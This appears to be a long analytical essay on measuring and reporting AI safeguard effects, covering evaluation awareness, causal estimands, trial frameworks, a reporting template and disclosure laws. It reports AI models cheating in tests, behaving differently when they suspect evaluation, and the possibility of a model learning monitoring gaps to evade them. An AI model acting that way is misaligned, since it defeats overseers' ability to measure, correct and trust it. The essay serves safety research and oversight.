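Taking part in a study can itself change the outcome. Dahabreh and colleagues mention a sleep trial in which everyone received a placebo, but researchers asked only a randomly chosen group for informed consent. The people who weren't asked reported sleeping better. Effects of being observed or studied are often called *Hawthorne effects*, and AI models seem to show similar effects.

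Tests contain clues that models can use to tell them from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to make this distinction, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5%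 of real ones.

A model's belief about a test's purpose seemed to affect its results more than whether it noticed the test. Infobae reports that runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material. Differences between tasks could explain that gap, but Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Announcing a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real situations, and six models from one company are a small sample.

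Newer models may respond differently to being told that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post from November 2026, peralice added a line to one test saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took only a couple of days, as very tentative.

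If the Fable 5.2 result holds up, estimates of a safeguard's effect from tests could be badly wrong. A monitor that stopped half of the cheating would prevent it in 17% of runs if the model didn't suspect a test, but in only 3.5% if it did. Tests would probably overstate the benefit for models like those that Hsu and Arnesen studied, which behaved worse in tests, so a developer can't assume that the error goes in a particular direction.

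One way to detect the problem is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during actual tests with how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for that caution, finding that a simple classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using only the internal activity of each of the six models it studied. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

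Randomising review during deployment avoids much of this because the tasks are real. It is less suitable for catastrophic harms, which nobody should wait to observe. For ordinary harms, the developer can also predict the number of harms before expanding review, then check the prediction afterwards. In the worked example, it would predict 270 harms in the next 10,000 tasks. Allowing for chance in both the estimate and the new count, a count of about 220 to 320 would be consistent with that prediction. A count near the present 370 would suggest that something had gone wrong. A count of 290 would fit the prediction, but it would also fit a forecast that a quarter of the harm removed from Group B would move to Group C.

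## Choosing the quantity and reporting it

Once a developer has estimated the harm rates in each group, it can calculate any of the effects in the worked example. The right one depends on the decision the developer has to make.

| Decision | Quantity | Worked example, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two measures | Harm that each prevents when used everywhere it can reach, compared with never using it: E[Y(0)] − E[Y(d)] | Review 190, automated monitor 230 |
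| Decide whether to extend coverage | Population intervention effect of the extension: E[Y] − E[Y(d)] | 100 |
| Place a limited number of reviews | Harm prevented per added review in each group | A: 0.5 per 100 reviews; B: 8 per 100 |
| Account for past incidents | Attributable effect, E[Y] − E[Y(1)], split by reach | 260, of which 100 within reach |
| Judge the risk that remains at release | Expected harm under the planned practice: E[Y(d)] | 270 |

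Someone choosing between two measures should compare each with never using it. Comparing them with present practice would understate the effect of whichever measure the developer already uses, because it would leave out the harm that measure now prevents. If both measures could be applied to every case, the quantity in the first row would be the average exposure effect.

When a developer is deciding whether to extend coverage, the baseline is present practice, because that is what will continue if the developer does nothing. Someone deciding where to use a fixed number of reviews needs a separate figure for each group, because a review in Group B prevents 16 times as much harm as one in Group A.

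Past incidents happened under the coverage in place at the time, so an account of them also starts from present harm. Separating the incidents that the measure could have reached from those it could not matters because a board that asks what went wrong usually wants to know what the company could have done.

The last row is a level of harm, not an effect. A measure that prevents 90% of harm may be enough for a model that would otherwise cause ten minor incidents a year, but not for one that would cause ten disasters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes developers first testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, then judging whether the risk that remains with the safeguards is acceptable. Nobody can count catastrophes in advance, so some developers model the remaining risk using tests of the safeguards and experts' estimates of how many attackers there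 are, how skilled they are and how long they would keep trying.

Some decisions need two of these quantities. Suppose the developer must sign a multi-year contract for either human review or the automated monitor, and can't afford both. The monitor prevents more harms today, 230 against 190, because it can run inside customers' closed networks (Group C). But review would prevent 350 if those customers admitted reviewers. Let q be the share of the contract during which reviewers have access to Group C. Review then prevents 190 + 160q harms on average, which is more than 230 only if q is above 25%. The developer therefore needs the effect within reach, the average exposure effect and a guess at q. If review only halved the harm in Group C, q would have to exceed 40%.

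### Writing the quantity down precisely

A formula such as E[Y] − E[Y(d)] doesn't specify which tasks count, what a reviewer may do or how long to wait for harm to appear. Medical researchers have several frameworks for writing down these details. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them.

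The simplest framework is PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Hernán and colleagues think it is good for starting a conversation but leaves too much out. For instance, "semaglutide therapy" doesn't specify how doctors adjust the dose or when a patient should stop. "Human review" is just as vague if nobody has decided what the agent does when the reviewer is unavailable.

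The second is E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators in the United States, Europe and China have adopted for drug trials. People often describe it as having five attributes:

- the population;
- the treatment conditions;
- the variable, meaning the outcome;
- the population-level summary, such as a difference in risk;
- the way of handling *intercurrent events*, which are events after treatment starts that change what the outcome means or whether it exists at all.

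Hernán and colleagues count only the first four as attributes and doubt that the guideline's drafters meant intercurrent events to be a fifth.

The third framework is the *target trial*. The analyst writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, even if the data will come from ordinary records. The protocol has six components that define the effect. The table below lists them for the extension of agent review, using invented details.

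| Target trial component | E9(R1) attribute | Extending agent review |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | Population | Every task that customers start with one version of the agent in June |
| Treatment strategies | Treatment conditions | Present review, or review of every task in Groups A and B before its actions take effect; in both, the agent proceeds if no reviewer answers within ten minutes |
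| Assignment | None | Random, by region |
| Outcome | Variable | Harm, as judged by an auditor who doesn't know whether a reviewer saw the task |
| Start and end of follow-up | None | From the start of the task until 30 days after it ends |
| Causal contrast | Population-level summary | Difference in harmed tasks per 10,000 if every region follows its strategy |

The ten-minute rule shows why the strategies need so much detail. The region is still following the protocol if a reviewer is slow and the agent proceeds after ten minutes, but not if an impatient customer bypasses the reviewer after two minutes. Similarly, a patient who stops semaglutide because of serious side effects may be following the treatment strategy, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is departing from it.

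E9(R1) instead lists the things that might go wrong and offers five strategies for dealing with them. Suppose some customers switch review off halfway through a task. The "treatment policy" strategy compares tasks as originally assigned, whether or not review was switched off. The "hypothetical" strategy estimates what would have happened if nobody had switched it off. The "composite" strategy counts switching off as a bad outcome, as well as harm. The "while on treatment" strategy counts only harm that occurs before review is switched off. The "principal stratum" strategy includes only customers who would have left review on regardless of which group they were assigned to.

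Hernán and colleagues object most to the last two, "while on treatment" and principal stratum. "While on treatment" is an instruction for handling data and doesn't define an effect. For agents, if customers tend to switch review off just before they do something risky, it would also miss the harm that matters most. Nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum, because we see each customer in only one group, so no developer could aim a policy at them.

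The target trial framework also requires the analyst to decide how to handle *competing events*, which prevent the outcome from occurring. A customer who gets tired of waiting for a reviewer and abandons the task can't later be harmed by it. The analyst can count such a task as harmless, but this credits review with preventing harm by driving the customer away. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate what review would do if nobody abandoned a task, but must then say how the developer would keep those customers. The first option is easier to defend, as long as the developer reports the number of abandoned tasks next to the effect.

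The paper concludes that the target trial framework includes everything useful in the other two. Hernán helped develop that framework, so the conclusion isn't neutral, but the argument about starting with the question seems right. However, none of the three frameworks is enough for safety measures with limited reach. A trial protocol usually excludes people who can't take the treatment. A developer that did the same would exclude Group C and correctly report an effect among 8,000 tasks, but its readers would never learn about the 200 harms in the other 2,000. The table above therefore makes every task eligible, including those that neither strategy would review.

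### Offering a measure and using it

Developers can often only offer a safety measure, as OpenAI does with auto-review in Codex. Suppose a developer offers review to a random half of its customers with risky tasks, and half of those offered it accept. Cautious customers are more likely to accept, so say that without review, harm would occur in 6% of the accepters' tasks and 14% of the decliners' tasks, an average of 10%. As in Group B, review prevents four-fifths of the harm.

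| Effect | How to calculate it | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Offering review to everyone | 0.5 × 4.8 | 2.4 points |
| Using review, among those who accept | 6% − 1.2% | 4.8 points |
| Everyone using review | 10% − 2% | 8 points |

Trial researchers call the first of these the *intention-to-treat effect*. It needs the fewest assumptions, because chance alone decided who got the offer. The second is the *complier-average causal effect*. Analysts can estimate it by dividing the first effect by the share who accepted, if the offer does not affect people who decline it. The third is the *per-protocol effect* of having everyone use review. Hernán and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the second and third.

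Researchers also make the cruder mistake of comparing the people who took the treatment with the whole control group. Here, subtracting the accepters' 1.2% from the 10% among customers who got no offer gives 8.8 points. This is larger than any of the three real effects because part of the difference comes from the accepters' caution, not from review.

A developer that will only ever recommend review should use the 2.4 points. This figure correctly measures what the offer achieves, although people sometimes call it "biased" because many customers ignore the offer. A developer considering compulsory review needs the difference between the first and third rows. Compulsory review would prevent another 5.6 points of harm, more than twice as much as the offer, because the customers who decline have the riskiest tasks.

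*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of the offer as the primary result and, separately, the complier-average effect as a check. Its 33 guidelines are for trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure how well they perform, but most would also suit a trial of a safeguard. They advise researchers to choose one primary outcome before the trial, register the plan publicly, track who used the tool, and use the same instruments to look for unintended harms in both groups.

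The guidelines also set a stricter threshold than usual for new causal claims about AI, a p-value below 0.005. The estimated benefit of extending review would easily meet it, since 100 harms is about seven standard errors from zero. The finding that review helps when an agent converts dates into timestamps would not meet it, because its p-value is about 0.02 even before correcting for the 49 groups in that study.

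A reviewer can test a claim by trying to rewrite it in the guidelines' standard form. The rewritten claim has to include the population and task, the assigned condition, the size of the effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison, the study period, and where further evidence is needed. A claim that doesn't fit this form probably goes beyond the study's evidence. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow it are more reliable.

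### A reporting template

A report on a measure that can't reach every case also needs entries for coverage, reach and the harm that remains. The following template is filled in for the worked example. The version numbers, dates and rate of wrongly blocked tasks are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | One agent task, from the first instruction to the last action |
| Measure and version | A person checks proposed actions before they take effect; agent version 3.1, reviewers' instructions from May |
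| Reach and reasons for exclusion | 8,000 of 10,000 tasks; the other 2,000 (Group C) run inside customers' closed networks |
| Present coverage | 3,000 tasks: 2,000 of 6,000 in Group A and 1,000 of 2,000 in Group B |
| Comparator | Present practice; also no review at all |
| Outcome and how it is detected | Harm found by blind audit in Groups A and B and reported by customers in Group C |
| Time span | Tasks started in June, plus 30 days |
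| Effect of reviewing everything within reach | 100 fewer harmed tasks than at present (95% interval 73 to 127); 190 fewer than with no review (141 to 239) |
| Remaining harm inside reach | 70 tasks (45 to 95) |
| Remaining harm outside reach | 200 tasks |
| Costs | 5,000 more reviews and about 50 more harmless tasks wrongly blocked |

The intervals are calculated from the records on the assumption that reviewed and unreviewed tasks within a group are alike and that reviewing one task doesn't affect another. A developer should state such assumptions beside the effect. If it suspects that a quarter of the harm removed from Group B will reappear in Group C, it should also report the effect under that assumption, which is that 80 harms are prevented.

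The version entry matters because AI systems change quickly and sometimes without notice. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. One said that while the team was designing an experiment, a publicly available model began refusing far more requests. The model's name hadn't changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If that happened halfway through a study of review, the agent might become less harmful for reasons unrelated to the reviewers.

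The comparator can be just as hard to define. Another researcher pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so the benefit of an assistant depends on which older tools the comparison group keeps. "No review" is ambiguous in the same way. If the developer's agent also runs in a sandbox, the 460 harms are those that occur without review but with the sandbox, and the report should mention the sandbox.

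The entry for detection shows a weakness in the example, because customers report the harm in Group C while auditors look for it in the other groups. If customers report only half of the harm, the true number in Group C is 400, not 200. This wouldn't change the estimated benefit of extending review, but would raise the remaining harm from 270 to 470.

The balance between harms prevented and harmless tasks blocked can also differ by group. Suppose reviewers wrongly block 1% of harmless tasks. In Group A, the extension would wrongly block about 40 tasks to prevent 20 harms. In Group B, it would wrongly block 9 tasks to prevent 80. A developer might reasonably accept the extension for Group B and refuse it for Group A.

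### Two true percentages

Using the figures in the template and the earlier calculation for full coverage, a developer could truthfully claim either that "review cuts harm by 76%" or that "extending review cuts harm by 27%".

The first claim compares no review with review of every task, which reduces harm from 460 to 110, or by 76% (350/460). The second compares present practice with review of every task that can be reviewed, which reduces harm from 370 to 270, or by 27% (100/370). The claims don't contradict each other because they have different starting points and end points.

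But readers can easily combine these figures wrongly. A manager who knows that the agent now causes 370 harms and reads that reviewing cuts harm by 76% may expect the extension to prevent 281 of them, when it would prevent 100. The present reviewers have already achieved part of the 76% reduction, and another part would require reviewers to enter Group C.

Both claims become much harder to misread when the developer writes them out with their numbers:

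- Reviewing all 10,000 tasks, including 2,000 that reviewers can't see, would leave 110 harmed, compared with 460 if nobody reviewed any.
- Extending review from 3,000 tasks to the 8,000 that reviewers can see would leave 270 harmed, compared with 370 now.

Although the longer versions are less suitable for a press release, a developer that publishes only the first percentage misrepresents its product, at least to the customers in Group C.

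### What developers disclose

OpenAI's statements after the Hugging Face incident include several items from the template. OpenAI named the measure, chain-of-thought monitoring, and gave its cost and its exact coverage for some workloads. For other workloads, it described the coverage only as "most" or "selected".

The results are less complete. OpenAI reported how early its upgraded monitor would have raised the alarm, but not how much harm that would have prevented. It also reported the reduction in attacks on outside systems without giving the baseline rate. OpenAI could fill several of these gaps by reporting one number for each.

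Other developers have tried a different format called a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 model explains how they work, argues that the remaining risk is low enough and lists what must remain true for the safeguards to stay effective. A similar list would be a good addition to the template. The estimate for agent review, for example, holds only while reviewers have enough time for each task.

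The Forum also says that developers commonly test safeguards both individually, for example by checking what share of dangerous requests a classifier catches, and in combination. Some also estimate how much the whole system reduces risk compared with an unprotected model. Such tests tend to produce figures like the 76%. If a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests it sees, but half of all dangerous requests go to downloaded copies of the model, it catches only 47.5% of the total. Readers can calculate the second figure from the first only if the developer also publishes coverage.

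Published results often leave out even basic facts about the tests. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers may not be able to tell from model cards (the documents developers publish with a new model) whether a study's participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

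### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, and uses third parties to assess how well they work. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

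New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly identical duties but requires the company to describe its methods "in detail". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer that breaks it, for example by not following its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

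Neither law requires a company to publish the coverage of a safeguard, the comparison behind a claim about it or the size of its effect. A company could comply by saying that it tested its safeguards and found them adequate. Both laws also cover only catastrophic risk, which is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from an agent deleting one customer's database is far below these thresholds.

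The ban on misleading statements may have more effect on how companies report their results. Under both laws, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announced that its safeguard cuts the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack by 76% but didn't mention that the safeguard can't reach a fifth of its users. A regulator could argue that the announcement is misleading even though the figure is correct, but it is unclear how a court would respond.

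Adding two questions to the incident reports could also help a good deal. Both laws direct a state office to set up a form for reporting critical safety incidents. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to cover whether the relevant safeguards were running, or whether they could have been. With those two answers, the office could at least count how many serious incidents occurred outside coverage and how many outside reach. It would still need to estimate what the safeguards would have done before it could turn those counts into an attributable fraction.

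Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Those who do recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. When a measure's coverage and effect change over time, continuous assessment suits it better than a single test before release. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may still shape the minimum that people around the world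 expect of developers.

### Openness about the gaps

The strongest argument against publishing a full template is that attackers could learn from it which kinds of task nobody reviews, and the harm might then move to those tasks. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share enough for others to defend themselves without giving malicious people a guide to misuse.

The danger of helping attackers is real, but it applies only to the rows for reach, coverage by group and perhaps the method of detection. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning the unit of analysis, the comparator, the time span, the width of the interval or the number of harmless tasks wrongly blocked. Security is therefore a poor reason to publish a percentage without its comparator.

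Even there, publishing totals reveals much less than publishing which tasks reviewers can't see. The developer in the example could publish that reviewers can't see 20% of its tasks and that, after the extension, 74% of the remaining harm would occur in those tasks. A reader would learn that hiring more reviewers won't solve the problem, and an attacker would still have to find out which tasks are in the 20%. Publishing that reviewers check 37.5% of the tasks they can see could also deter some misuse.

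Some gaps are already known. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, for example, knows that the developer's classifiers don't monitor their use of it. Keeping gaps secret also does little good when the harm comes from an agent's mistakes, since an agent that deletes the wrong files by accident isn't looking for an unmonitored place to do it. Secrecy may help more against a model that deliberately avoids monitoring, because such a model could learn about the gaps from published text.

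The developer can share the sensitive rows privately with people who need them. Customers in Group C should know that nobody reviews their agents' actions, so they can add their own checks. A regulator or outside auditor needs the full breakdown by group to judge whether the developer has defined its reach too narrowly.

Both state laws already allow something like this. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. A confidential table of coverage and reach would be especially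 valuable in them, because OpenAI's safeguards were thinnest for internal use before the Hugging Face incident.
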